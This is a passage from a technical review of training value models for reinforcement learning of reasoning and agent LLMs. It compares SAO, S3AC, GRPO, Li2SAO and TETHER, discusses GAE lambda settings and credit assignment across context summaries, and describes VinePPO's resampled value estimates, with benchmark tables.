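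1. Copy the policy and add a value head with very small random weights. Larger weights produce large random predictions, which training must first undo. Shen and colleagues use a standard deviation of $1/(H+1)$, where $H$ is the length of the internal vector. For their 35-billion-parameter model, this is about 0.0005. Compared with a standard deviation of 0.01, it cut the early loss from 0.72 to 0.45, but by the end of pretraining the gap had narrowed to 0.24 against 0.21.

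2. Freeze the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, and train the rest. Hou and colleagues found that the value model's gradients were much larger than the policy's and that most of the instability came from these layers. They suspect that the layers already pick out the relevant tokens well enough. When they trained the whole value model during reinforcement learning, accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 97.3% to 90.6%. On BeyondAIME, a harder set of problems, it hardly changed, from 74.8% to 74.5%.

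3. Raise the limit for gradient clipping from 1 to 10. Gradient clipping shrinks the whole gradient by a common factor whenever its length exceeds the limit. If the head computes $w\cdot h$ from the internal vector $h$, and the prediction error is $e$, then the head's own gradient is $e\,h$ and the gradient passed to the rest of the network is $e\,w$. Since $w$ starts out tiny, the head dominates. In the first ten updates of the 35-billion-parameter model, the head's 2,048 weights accounted for more than 99% of the squared gradient, so clipping on their account would have shrunk the updates to all other layers too.

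4. Pretrain on rollouts from policies of different strengths, with the final reward as the target at every token. The starting policy seldom succeeds with a long answer. Of its answers longer than 24,000 tokens, 5% were correct, compared with 62% for the policy after 1,600 updates. A value model trained only on the starting policy could therefore learn that long answers almost always fail, and would then undervalue them as the policy improves.

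5. During reinforcement learning, update the value model more than the policy, because its predictions go out of date whenever the policy changes. SAO makes two value updates for each policy update. S3AC goes through each batch twice for the value model and once for the policy, with a learning rate five times as high. When Hou and colleagues made only one value update per batch, accuracy fell to 95.0% on AIME 2025 and to 69.8% on BeyondAIME.

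The evidence for these steps is uneven. The looser clip reduced the share of clipped updates from 99.7% to 12.5%, but the final value loss was 0.20 with either clip and with no clipping. Pretraining on varied policies gave an average benchmark score of 80.8, compared with 79.9 for the starting policy alone. But the varied collection held almost ten times as many tokens, so the gain may come partly from the extra data. Collecting rollouts from stronger policies also requires earlier training runs that produced those policies.

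### Comparisons with group baselines

SAO is designed for asynchronous training, in which the policy learns from rollouts as they arrive instead of waiting for a full batch. Groups are poorly suited to this because the policy may have changed by the time a group's slowest rollout finishes. Hou and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active per token, to solve mathematics problems using Python. Each batch held 128 rollouts, from 128 prompts for SAO and 16 for GRPO.

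Standard GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps, so the researchers added SAO's safeguard, which drops any token whose probability has changed too much since the model wrote it. The accuracies in per cent were as follows.

| Benchmark | SAO | GRPO with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 97.3 | 93.5 |
| BeyondAIME | 74.8 | 70.8 |
| HMMT, November 2025 | 88.3 | 84.0 |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 74.0 | 70.0 |

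AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the difference there is about one problem, but the gaps on the other sets are similar in size. In a separate run on software repair, SAO solved 29.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and the improved GRPO solved 27.0%.

These results depend on the value model. When the researchers replaced it with the average of the last eight rewards for each prompt, accuracy on AIME 2025 dropped to 79.8%. Two versions that gave the agent one value per turn scored 85.8% and 87.3% after 400 steps, compared with 89.8% for one value per token. Hou and colleagues report that SAO was used in training GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters.

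Shen and colleagues tested S3AC on models of very different sizes. They compared it with an improved GRPO that used DAPO's higher clipping limit and its filter for groups with identical grades. Both methods used groups. The scores are averages over three to seven benchmarks.

| Model | S3AC | Improved GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43.3 | 42.7 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 31.4 | 29.5 |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 80.5 | 76.4 |
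| Intern-S2-397B | 87.3 | 85.1 |

The methods score similarly on the small models, and Shen and colleagues advise caution about small gaps on R1-Distill because repeated evaluations varied. S3AC led on all seven benchmarks at 35 billion parameters and on all five at 397 billion. Shen and colleagues did not systematically repeat training runs with different random seeds, so it is unclear how much of each gap is due to chance.

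Part of the gain at 35 billion parameters comes from choosing better prompts. The value model can estimate a prompt's difficulty before the policy writes anything, which helps to avoid groups with identical grades. S3AC combines this estimate with the prompt's record of past successes into an estimated success rate $\hat p$, and accepts the prompt with probability

$$a = a_{\min} + (1-a_{\min})\,4\hat p\,(1-\hat p)$$

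With the usual minimum of 0.3, S3AC always accepts a prompt with a 50% success rate and accepts one with a 5% success rate 43% of the time. Without this selection, the score was 79.0, still 2.6 points above the improved GRPO. The 397-billion-parameter run did not use the selection.

The contrast is greater with single rollouts. S3AC averaged 80.9 on the 35-billion-parameter model, while REINFORCE++ and FlashREINFORCE, which use the batch average as a baseline, peaked at 70.4 and 67.4 and then declined. A batch average treats failures on hard and easy prompts alike. With rewards of −1 and +1, S3AC gave long failed answers an average advantage close to zero on hard prompts and below −1 on easy ones. On R1-Distill-1.5B, however, FlashREINFORCE scored slightly higher than S3AC, at 30.4 against 29.8.

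Groups remain useful even with a value model. The single-rollout score of 80.9 came from batches of 8,192 rollouts, twice as many as in the group run. When both used prompt selection and batches of 4,096 rollouts, groups of eight scored 80.5 and single rollouts 76.9. *VAPO* similarly reports 60% with 16 rollouts per prompt and 55% with one, for the same total number of rollouts. Single rollouts are therefore useful mainly when waiting for a group causes long delays or the environment allows only one attempt.

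### Starting without large-scale pretraining

Hou and colleagues found it essential to pretrain the value model on a large collection of rollouts, but their pretrained model is not public. In *Li2SAO*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reproduced SAO without it, training Qwen3-4B for 500 steps. They tested the mathematics task with text alone and with a Python tool.

The value model got only ten updates before the policy began to learn. Its explained variance was then about −3 for text alone and −5 with the tool, meaning that its errors varied about four and six times as much as the quantity it was meant to predict. It didn't match a constant guess until about step 30 for text alone and step 36 with the tool, so early policy updates were noisy. After 100 steps, the reproduction's accuracy on AIME problems from 2024 to 2026 was 9.9 points behind GRPO's for text alone and 6.0 points behind with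 the tool. By step 500, it was still 1.7 points behind for text alone but 1.4 points ahead with the tool. Bai and colleagues attribute the difference between the two settings to the longer chain of decisions in tool use, where one grade covers an early plan, a tool call and a later mistake.

Their solution, Li2SAO, begins with groups of eight rollouts per prompt. The policy learns from GRPO advantages, while the value model trains on each reward minus its group's mean. Subtracting the mean prevents the value model from reducing its error just by recognising easy prompts, without learning to tell good reasoning from bad. Training also skips the shared opening of rollouts with different grades, since nothing in it shows which will succeed. An extra loss term pushes the final value of a correct rollout above that of a wrong one.

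Li2SAO switches permanently to single rollouts once the value model has, for ten steps in a row, kept its explained variance within groups above 0.2 and ranked more than 65% of the pairs of correct and wrong answers in the right order. The switch can happen at step 60 at the earliest and step 150 at the latest. Accuracy, averaged over the three years of AIME, changed as follows:

| Task | Step | GRPO | SAO without pretraining | Li2SAO |
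|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 100 | 35.1 | 25.2 | 42.5 |
| Text alone | 500 | 63.6 | 61.9 | 67.0 |
| Python tool | 100 | 51.4 | 45.4 | 52.2 |
| Python tool | 500 | 61.8 | 63.2 | 64.6 |

Large-scale pretraining is therefore one way to avoid a bad start, and a group baseline can replace it, at least for a small model on mathematics. The comparison does not include SAO's original pretrained value model, so it does not show whether replacing pretraining with a group baseline reduces performance, or by how much.

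### Giving the value model information the policy lacks

A value model is needed only during training, so its input can include information that the policy won't have when it answers real questions, such as the correct answer. If the correct answer is 1,683, a value model that is given this number can more easily predict whether a half-finished trace will reach it. Without the number, the value model has to solve part of the problem itself.

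The extra information must not bias the update. Besides the prompt and the text so far, written $c$, a baseline may use extra information $z$ if, given $c$, this is statistically independent of the next token $v$. The expected contribution of the baseline $b$ then splits into two factors, and the second is zero, as in the earlier proof:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b(c,z)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(v\mid c)\,\big|\,c\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[b(c,z)\,\big|\,c\big]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(v\mid c)\,\big|\,c\big]=0$$

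A reference answer meets this condition because it was fixed before the policy wrote anything. The other rollouts of the same prompt and their rewards also meet it, because the policy samples them independently. The rest of the trace, its reward, and any feedback on it do not, because they all depend on the token in question. In their training system, Venkatraman and colleagues compute a trace's advantages before the value model trains on that trace, since its outcome would otherwise affect its own baseline.

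If the value model received the trace's own reward, it would predict that reward at every token. Every advantage and every change in value would then be zero. Manvi and colleagues confirmed this by training a value model with the finished trace and its reward as input. Its training error fell to zero, and its predictions were uncorrelated with the token-by-token values of their best model. The correlation was 0.70 for a model given the reference answer and 0.57 for one given no extra information.

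Venkatraman and colleagues tested permitted kinds of information on a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. The value model received the correct answer for short reasoning puzzles and the solved grid for Sudoku, where the policy fills in one cell per turn. For a task of predicting what a program does, it received the other three rollouts in the group and their rewards. In every setting, the informed value model led to a higher training reward than an ordinary one. It also led to a higher training reward than the group mean in the settings that used groups. The gain was largest in Sudoku, where judging a single move can require solving most of the puzzle.

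Each of these advantages was the final reward minus the value, so the extra information could help only by reducing noise. Without that information, the value model was less dependable. It beat the group mean on the puzzles but did slightly worse on programs and clearly worse on Sudoku.

Manvi and colleagues gave the value model many rollouts of the same problem, up to 32 in the prediction tests, each with its reward. They call this in-context value learning. The mean reward is a good estimate of the value at the start of a trace, and for later points the value model can use similar reasoning in the other rollouts. Each doubling of the number of rollouts cut the prediction loss by about 10%.

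To check the token values directly, they took nine points in each of 16 traces and had the policy write eight continuations from each point. The squared difference between the predicted and measured success rates was as follows.

| Part of the trace | Ordinary value model | With other rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Middle third | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Last third | 0.05 | 0.02 |

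In the middle of the trace, the ordinary value model did worse than always predicting 0.5, which would keep the error at or below 0.25. The sample is small, and eight continuations give only a rough measurement, but the improvement appears in all three parts.

The team then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 1,024 rollouts, keeping the value model fixed. GRPO raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 9.5% to 19.0%. PPO's results depended on how it used the value model's predictions to compute advantages.

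| Value model | Mostly final reward (lambda 0.99) | Change in value only (lambda 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.3 | 11.5 |
| With other rollouts | 16.6 | 29.3 |

The better value model made no useful difference when the advantages relied mostly on the final reward. When the advantages relied only on changes in value, training with the better model beat GRPO by ten points, while training with the ordinary value model did much worse than before. Assigning precise credit to single tokens seems to require both accurate values and an advantage that uses them directly.

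The size of this gain calls for some caution because the value model had already learned from 32 rollouts for each prompt in a large collection, and GRPO had no access to those data. Simply fine-tuning the policy on the collection's correct answers reached only 13.0%, so the extra data alone do not explain the result. But the test covered only one small model on mathematics, and a longer run would have to keep updating the value model as the policy changed.

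### Mixing values with the group mean

Since an ordinary value model can be worse than a group mean, especially early in training, Venkatraman and colleagues also combine the two. Their method, TETHER, uses the baseline

$$b=(1-\rho)\,B+\rho\,V$$

where $B$ is the average reward of the other rollouts in the group, $V$ is the value model's prediction, and $\rho$ is a weight between 0 and 1. Training starts with $\rho=0$, the pure group baseline. After each batch, the algorithm finds the weight that would have predicted the rewards best, which for a large sample is

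$$\rho^*=\frac{\mathbb{E}[(R-B)(V-B)]}{\mathbb{E}[(V-B)^2]}$$

limited to the range from 0 to 1. The numerator is large when the value model departs from the group mean in the direction of the actual reward. A running average of these weights sets $\rho$ for the next batch. Using it on the same batch would let a trace's reward influence its own baseline.

TETHER beat the ordinary value model on all four tasks tested. It also beat the group mean on reasoning puzzles and formal proofs, matched it on programs and trailed it on Sudoku. The weight on the value model rose highest in Sudoku, even though the value model alone did worst there. Venkatraman and colleagues suspect that the value model's poor early predictions hold the policy back and that the policy never catches up. This fits *Li2SAO*, where starting with a group baseline also improved the final result.

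### Costs and objections

Hou and colleagues say that a value model of the same size as the policy roughly doubles the memory needed for training. S3AC took 27% to 40% more time per policy update than the improved GRPO. Venkatraman and colleagues added two eight-GPU machines to every run with a value model, one to train the model and one to compute its predictions, doubling their smallest set-up from two machines to four. None of these comparisons gives GRPO the same total computing power as the methods with a value model, and some of those methods' reported advantage might disappear if GRPO had as much.

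Using the extra computing power for larger groups has limited benefit, however. For a prompt with a 50% success rate, going from 8 to 16 rollouts reduces the typical error of the leave-one-out baseline from 0.19 to 0.13, but it halves the number of prompts in a batch of fixed size. The baseline also stays the same throughout the trace. Venkatraman and colleagues suggest that developers may be able to pretrain a value model once and use it in several runs, which would spread the computation across them. Adding a value model is still a considerable burden for a team whose GRPO pipeline already works.

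If advantages depend on the value model's later predictions, errors in those predictions can bias the update and push the policy in the wrong direction, as they did in VC-PPO's starting point and in the ordinary value model with a lambda of 0. Subtracting the value from the final reward avoids this bias, because the update is correct on average however bad the predictions are. However, bad predictions still add noise, and the method no longer immediately penalizes a mistake in a successful trace.

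In the purely theoretical paper *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO*, Shao and Cheng (2025) doubt that a value model can guide single steps at all. One of their arguments is that in a long trace, the chance of success may hardly change from one early token to the next, so errors in the predictions can hide the difference. If the value rises from 0.5 to 1 over 30,000 tokens, the average change is less than 0.00002 per token. The changes need not be spread evenly, though. In examples from Shen and colleagues, the predicted value jumped when the trace identified the right candidate answers, and in examples from Manvi and colleagues, it dropped at an arithmetic slip. These selected examples show that a value model can mark decisive points, but not how often it does.

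Shao and Cheng also argue that neural networks tend to learn smooth functions, whereas one wrong step can ruin a proof. A value model may average over the sudden drop in value and miss the mistake. The ordinary value model's large mid-trace errors support this objection, and VinePPO, which measures values by sampling continuations, also reports that value networks are inaccurate. But the errors were smaller when the model received other rollouts as input, which suggests that missing information is part of the problem, as well as smoothness.

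Finally, they object that a single probability of success cannot explain why one continuation is better or separate a crucial deduction from a minor improvement in style. The policy gradient can be computed without an explanation, and a change of style that doesn't affect the chance of success should get no credit if the aim is a correct answer. But the objection does point to a limit of the reward itself, because even a perfect value model trained on final answers would give a high score to a faulty argument that reliably ends in the right number.

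## Setting how far back the final reward reaches

With a value model, credit for a token can come from the final reward or from the value model's predictions a little further along the trace. The standard way to combine the two is generalized advantage estimation (GAE), in which the parameter lambda sets the balance between them. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) used GAE to teach simulated robots to walk in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, and it later became part of PPO.

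### From prediction errors to an advantage

GAE starts from the one-step prediction error, which compares the value before a token with the value after it:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(c_{t+1}) - V(c_t)$$

Here $c_t$ is the prompt plus the text before token $t$, $V$ is the value model's prediction, and $r_t$ is any reward that arrives right after the token. With an outcome reward, $r_t$ is zero until the last token, where it equals the final reward $R$, and the value after that token is zero. The discount $\gamma$ shrinks later rewards unless it is 1. If each step in the trace with the miscount and the repair counts as one token, the four errors are then 0, −0.4, +0.5 and +0.4.

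Adding up the errors of consecutive tokens cancels the predictions in between. With a discount of 1, two errors give $V(c_{t+2})-V(c_t)$, three give $V(c_{t+3})-V(c_t)$, and the sum up to the end of the trace gives $R-V(c_t)$. Each sum is an estimate of the advantage of token $t$. GAE averages them with the weights $(1-\lambda)$, $(1-\lambda)\lambda$, $(1-\lambda)\lambda^2$ and so on. The remaining weight goes to the longest sum, the only one that contains the final reward. An error $l$ tokens ahead occurs in every sum that extends that far, and the weights of those sums add up to $\lambda^l$. The average therefore simplifies to

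$$A_t=\sum_{l=0}^{T-t}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

Training software can compute this from the end of the trace backwards, since $A_t=\delta_t+\gamma\lambda A_{t+1}$. For the example, this gives the following credits.

| Step | Lambda 0 | Lambda 0.5 | Lambda 0.95 | Lambda 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lists the multiples | 0 | −0.03 | +0.41 | +0.5 |
| 2. Miscounts them | −0.4 | −0.05 | +0.44 | +0.5 |
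| 3. Corrects the count | +0.5 | +0.7 | +0.88 | +0.9 |
| 4. Finds the answer | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 |

In this trace, the miscount receives a penalty only if lambda is below about 0.55. Above that, the later repair and the correct answer outweigh the miscount.

### Noise and bias

With a lambda of 1, the miscount gets its ideal credit of −0.4 only on average. In any single trace it gets either +0.5 or −0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.3 across traces. With a lambda of 0 and perfect predictions, it gets −0.4 every time.

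But if the value model fails to detect the miscount, a lambda of 0 never penalizes it, no matter how many traces are collected. With a lambda of 1, the average stays at −0.4. Schulman and colleagues consider bias the more harmful problem because a biased method may reach a poor solution even with unlimited samples. How low lambda can safely go depends on how accurate the value model is, as in the experiment by Manvi and colleagues.

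A discount below 1 also reduces noise, but Schulman and colleagues point out that it biases the update even if the predictions are perfect, whereas a lambda below 1 does so only if they are wrong. With a discount of 0.99, a correct answer 1,000 tokens away would earn only 0.00004 of its full reward, which would push the policy towards short answers. Developers of language models therefore usually set the discount to 1.

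### Why 0.95 fails on long traces

The usual lambda of 0.95 comes from work on simulated robots and Atari games. Yuan and colleagues explain that rewards in those settings accumulate throughout an episode and their total is noisy, so reducing noise is worth some bias. A reasoning model typically gets one reward, at the end.

The weights 1, 0.95, 0.95² and so on add up to 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, so a token's advantage reflects roughly the next 20 tokens. The final error, which contains the reward, has a weight of 0.6% for a token 100 tokens earlier and about 5 × 10⁻²³ for one 1,000 tokens earlier. If the predicted value doesn't drop until 500 tokens after a miscount, when the numbers fail to add up, the drop has practically no effect on the miscount's advantage.

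A lambda of 0.99 extends the final reward's reach to only 100 tokens. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) tested this setting on 1,460 mathematics problems that its 1.5-billion-parameter model could already solve, so a sound method should reach nearly full reward. With a modified form of PPO, training was stable at a lambda of 1 but unstable at 0.99.

Part of the trouble lay in the value model, which sometimes predicted values outside the possible range of 0 to 1. Qi and colleagues passed its raw output $z$ through a function that cannot leave that range:

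$$V=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan z$$

This change made training stable at 0.99 as well. If training is unstable at a low lambda, the cause may therefore be a fault in the value model, which raising lambda to 1 would hide but not fix.

### Separate settings for the value model and the policy

Lambda also affects how the value model is trained. In many PPO implementations, the value model learns to predict the advantage plus its earlier prediction, $A_t+V_{\text{old}}(c_t)$. With a lambda of 1, this target is the final reward. With a lower lambda, the target includes the value model's earlier predictions, and far from the end of a long trace it consists almost entirely of them.

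Explained variance, the usual check on a value model, can then be misleading. In the test by Qi and colleagues, explained variance measured against such a target quickly approached 1 because the value model had become good at predicting its own predictions, even though the policy's training remained unstable.

This is why VC-PPO trains its value model on the full final reward. Yuan and colleagues set lambda separately for the value model and the policy. They keep the policy's at 0.95, which makes its advantages less noisy and should help it learn faster. In *VAPO*, the score on AIME 2024 fell from 60% to 33% without this separation.

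Yuan and colleagues also argue that training the value model with a different lambda from the policy's adds no bias. Their derivation shows that the prediction before the token drops out on average, like any baseline. But the later predictions remain in the formula whenever the policy's lambda is below 1, and their errors bias the update. Using separate lambdas makes those errors smaller but doesn't remove the bias they cause.

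### Scaling lambda with length

A fixed lambda also treats short and long traces differently. At 0.99, the first token of a 50-token answer keeps about 60% of the weight on the final reward, and the first token of a 5,000-token answer keeps practically none. *VAPO* introduced a rule that adapts lambda to the length $L$ of the trace:

$$\lambda=1-\frac{1}{\alpha L}$$

Since the weights add up to about $1/(1-\lambda)=\alpha L$, the reach is a fixed share $\alpha$ of the trace. The weight on the final reward at the first token is roughly

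$$\left(1-\frac{1}{\alpha L}\right)^{L}\approx e^{-1/\alpha}$$

which hardly depends on length. With an $\alpha$ of 1.5, the value used in SAO, the first token keeps about 51% of the weight whether the trace has 1,000 tokens or 30,000.

*Limite 1B* (Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues, 2026), a technical report on the one-billion-parameter mathematics model Violetto, fixes the weight directly by setting lambda to $0.5^{1/L}$, so that $\lambda^L$ is always 0.5. This is almost the same as setting $\alpha$ to 1.44.

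| Rule | Lambda at 1,000 tokens | Lambda at 30,000 tokens | First token's weight on the final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | practically 0 |
| $\alpha$ = 0.05 (*VAPO*) | 0.98 | 0.99933 | 0.0000002% |
| $\alpha$ = 0.4 (Qi and colleagues) | 0.9975 | 0.99992 | 8% |
| $0.5^{1/L}$ (Prignano and colleagues) | 0.99931 | 0.999977 | 50% |
| $\alpha$ = 1.5 (Hou and colleagues) | 0.99933 | 0.999978 | 51% |

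The same formula therefore serves very different purposes. With VAPO's own $\alpha$ of 0.05, the final reward reaches back over 5% of the trace, or 1,500 tokens out of 30,000. The first token still gets almost nothing directly from that reward, so the early part of the trace depends on the value model to carry information back. Even so, the AIME score was 60% with length adaptation and 45% without it.

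The evidence for any particular $\alpha$ is weaker. In the small test by Qi and colleagues, the model learned the training problems fastest with a fixed lambda of 0.99, but its accuracy on AIME 2025 then declined. With a lambda of 1, it learned more slowly but avoided the decline, and an $\alpha$ of 0.4 gave the best compromise. Violetto's accuracy on AIME 2026 rose from 91.4% to 94.0% over the 59 updates that used its rule, but Prignano and colleagues attribute the improvement to both the value model and a stronger starting point. They did not compare different lambdas.

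Venkatraman and colleagues warn that a coarse search can miss the useful settings of lambda. For answers of 8,192 tokens, they tried about 0.999888, at which the final reward keeps 40% of its weight at the first token. At that length, even 0.999 would leave only 0.03%. DeepSeek-R1's developers reported comparing only 0.95 and 1, so their result leaves the values in between untested.

Setting lambda to 1 is the simplest way to avoid the problem, and some developers do this. *Segmental Advantage Estimation* (2026) argues that this gives up the noise reduction of a lower lambda and much of the potential for precise credit. A single token often carries little information, so predicting after every token adds more error than guidance. The paper proposes dividing the trace into segments and using the value model's predictions only at their boundaries.

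### How batch size changes the choice

Larger batches average out noise but leave bias unchanged, so the best lambda also depends on how many rollouts go into each update. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, express this through the angle between an update and the true gradient. If the cosine of the angle is 1, the update points in exactly the right direction. For a batch of $B$ rollouts, the expected cosine is about

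$$\frac{a}{\sqrt{1+n/B}}$$

where $a$ is the cosine for the average update and $n$ measures the noise. Bias lowers $a$, which sets a ceiling that no batch size can exceed.

In an invented example, a method with a low lambda has $a=0.8$ and $n=100$, while GRPO has $a=0.95$ and $n=1{,}000$. With 100 rollouts, the low-lambda method is clearly better, with a cosine of 0.57 against GRPO's 0.29. GRPO overtakes it at about 2,100 rollouts, and with 10,000 the cosines are 0.80 for the low-lambda method and 0.91 for GRPO.

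Wei and colleagues tested the formula on simulated control tasks, using about two million rollouts to estimate the true gradient. The formula closely predicted the measured cosines. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics. With 4 or 16 rollouts per update, the best PPO version beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points. With 1,024 or more, GRPO beat the PPO version with an $\alpha$ of 0.1 and tied with the versions at 0.5 and 1.5.

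For command-line agents with traces of up to 65,536 tokens, PPO with an $\alpha$ of 0.5 or 1.5 led by up to 5.9 points at 128 and 512 rollouts, but all methods were within 0.6 points of each other at 2,048. With an $\alpha$ of 0.5, PPO at 128 rollouts matched GRPO at 512, using an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. At 2,048 rollouts, GRPO used 18% to 29% fewer GPU-hours than PPO.

These figures support using the value model's predictions lightly, especially when rollouts take a lot of compute. They don't establish that 51% is better than 100%, since a lambda of 1 scored almost the same as an $\alpha$ of 1.5 in the control tasks. Wei and colleagues did not make that comparison on language models, and they trained each agent version only once.

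### Skipping over tool output

An agent's trace alternates between text the policy wrote and text returned by a tool, such as an error message or a web page. The policy can't learn from credit for the tool's tokens because it did not choose them. If GAE runs through them anyway, it adds the value model's errors on those tokens. It also counts them as distance between the policy's earlier tokens and the final reward. At a lambda of 0.9995, a log file of 2,000 tokens would cut the weight of everything after it to 37%.

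Hou and colleagues use a version for SAO that jumps over tool output. If $e$ is the last token of one action and $b$ the first token of the next, the calculation at the boundary is

$$A_e=r_e+\gamma V(c_b)-V(c_e)+\gamma\lambda A_b$$

Suppose an agent edits a program and the tests then fail, lowering the predicted chance of success from 0.6 to 0.2. The last token of the edit is assigned the 0.4 drop, and lambda determines how much of that drop also reaches earlier tokens.

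Hou and colleagues describe this as filtering out the randomness of the environment. The jump removes the predictions made inside the tool output, but luck in the tool's result still affects the credit because the text before $b$ includes that result. Their ablations found that estimating one value per turn did worse than one per token, but they did not compare GAE with and without the jump.

### Credit across summaries

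Some tasks are too long for the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. Many agents handle this with context compaction, in which the agent summarizes its work when the window is nearly full, then continues from the summary and its most recent turns. A fact missing from the summary can ruin the task much later, so training also needs to assign credit to the summary.

Li, Hou and colleagues (July 2026) tested how much the summary matters in their paper on the *CompactionRL* method by changing the model that wrote the summaries while keeping the acting model fixed. Success on SWE-bench Verified ranged from 49.0% to 55.5%.

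CompactionRL trains summaries and actions together on the final reward of the task. Each summary, and each stretch of work between summaries, becomes a separate training segment. If GAE treats every segment as a complete trace, it places the final reward at the end of each one, and early segments appear much closer to the outcome than they were. The correction multiplies the advantages in segment $s$ by

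$$(\gamma\lambda)^{N_{>s}}$$

where $N_{>s}$ is the number of tokens that the policy wrote in all later segments. Take three segments of 10,000 tokens and a lambda of 1 − 1/45,000. The last token of the first segment then gets 64% of the weight on the final reward instead of 100%, which matches its true distance from the end.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that this is an approximation. Exact GAE would pass prediction errors from each segment back to the one before, so the training software could no longer process segments in parallel. The approximation shrinks even errors that occur right next to a token. If an early mistake immediately lowers the value, exact GAE would apply the full penalty, but CompactionRL applies only 64% of it in this example.

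The method still improved results. Li and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion parameters, on software tasks with a window of 80,000 tokens and up to three summaries. All versions below used summaries during testing, and scores are percentages.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 59.8 | 21.3 |
| GRPO-based training with summaries | 61.8 | 21.3 |
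| CompactionRL without the distance correction | 63.0 | 22.5 |
| CompactionRL without training on summary tokens | 64.5 | 21.7 |
| Full CompactionRL | 66.4 | 26.2 |

The distance correction accounts for about three to four points. The SWE-bench figures cover a sample of 200 tasks, and each score averages repeated tests rather than repeated training runs. The benefit depends on using summaries after training. With a single window of 160,000 tokens and no summaries, a model trained with CompactionRL scored 61.8% on SWE-bench Verified, while a model trained in that setting scored 64.0%. Li and colleagues report that GLM-5.2's training included CompactionRL.

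CompactionRL still rewards a summary only according to how the whole task turned out. *RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, November 2026) adds a more direct measure, based on the idea that a good summary should leave the agent's behaviour unchanged. After the agent has continued from a summary, the training software computes two probabilities for each token in the continuation, one given the summary and one given the full history. The further apart the two sets of probabilities are, the lower the reward for the summary.

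The actions after the summary get a signal of their own. Each token receives the extra advantage

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\text{token}\mid\text{full history})}{\pi_\theta(\text{token}\mid\text{summary})}$$

A token with a probability of 60% given the full history but 20% given the summary gets log 3, or about +1.1. Training multiplies both signals by a small weight and adds them to the usual GRPO advantage. RECAP therefore needs no value model, lambda or extra rollouts.

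Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B with a context window of 32,000 tokens. Compared with GRPO on the task reward alone, RECAP raised accuracy from 58.2% to 62.8% on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of web research, and from 46.8% to 51.1% on SWE-bench Verified. GRPO with a context window of 128,000 tokens and no summaries reached 63.8% and 55.5% on the same tests.

The two signals worked best together. Rewarding only the summaries lowered accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus to 56.7%, while training only the later actions raised it to 60.3%. The BrowseComp-Plus result is uncertain because the test has only 150 questions and RECAP's score had a standard deviation of 3.9 points across evaluations.

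RECAP also judges a summary against the policy's behaviour with the full history. If the agent was already pursuing a wrong idea, a summary that preserves the idea scores well, and only the task reward penalises it. Jiang and colleagues tested one small model in two domains and suggest combining RECAP with a value model.

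## Resampling from the middle of a trace to measure a step

The chances of success in the example with the miscount and the repair were invented, but a developer can measure real ones. The policy receives the trace up to the end of the miscount and writes the rest several times, and a checker grades the answers. The share of correct answers estimates the value at that point. Repeating this from just before the miscount estimates the value one step earlier, and subtracting that from the later value gives the credit for the step. Unlike a learned value model, this method needs no second network.

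### What VinePPO measures

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025), in *VinePPO*, replaced PPO's value model with this measurement. Their method splits each solution into short steps, mostly at line breaks and punctuation, and samples $K$ continuations from every boundary, by default nine. If $c$ is the text before a step, $c'$ the text after it and $R_k$ the reward of continuation $k$, then

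$$\hat V(c)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}R_k,\qquad \hat A=\hat V(c')-\hat V(c)$$

Every token in the step gets the same advantage $\hat A$. The policy is trained only on the original trace, and the continuations are used to estimate values.

In the paper's opening example, the chance of success rises from 0.4 to 1.0 at one step and stays the same at the others. In another example, the model finds the lowest or highest point of a parabola by completing the square. The step where it works out which number to add gets +0.2, the step where it adds that number gets +0.5, and the other six get 0. In a third example, the model puts a number into the wrong function. That step gets −0.6 and the later ones get 0, since the chance of success can't fall much further. Most steps in a sample of competition problems likewise had little or no effect.

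A step can be necessary and still have a credit of 0. The solution to the parabola problem needs its last lines, but the policy would write them almost every time anyway.

Small samples also make the credits noisy. When the true value is 0.5, an estimate from nine continuations has a typical error of 0.17, and the difference between two such estimates has a typical error of 0.24. In one published example, two correct and routine steps in adding fractions get −0.3 and +0.4. A single estimate that was too low between the two steps would produce this pattern. Detecting a change of 0.05 at twice the standard error would take about 800 continuations at each point. Training can tolerate the noise because the estimate is correct on average even with one continuation, so errors cancel over many traces. When Kazemnejad and colleagues tried one, three and nine continuations, accuracy rose with each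 increase.

### Learned values against measured ones

The same method can test a learned value model. Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled 256 continuations from each step, which brings the typical error down to 0.03 or less, and used the results as a reference. They counted a prediction as correct if it came within 0.05 of the reference. For a 7-billion-parameter model on competition problems, the value model's accuracy started low and rose to 65% during training, while estimates from nine continuations were 70% to 90% accurate throughout.

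They then sampled five next steps from the same point and checked which one each method rated highest. For most of training, the value model picked the best step barely more often than chance, while VinePPO picked it reliably.

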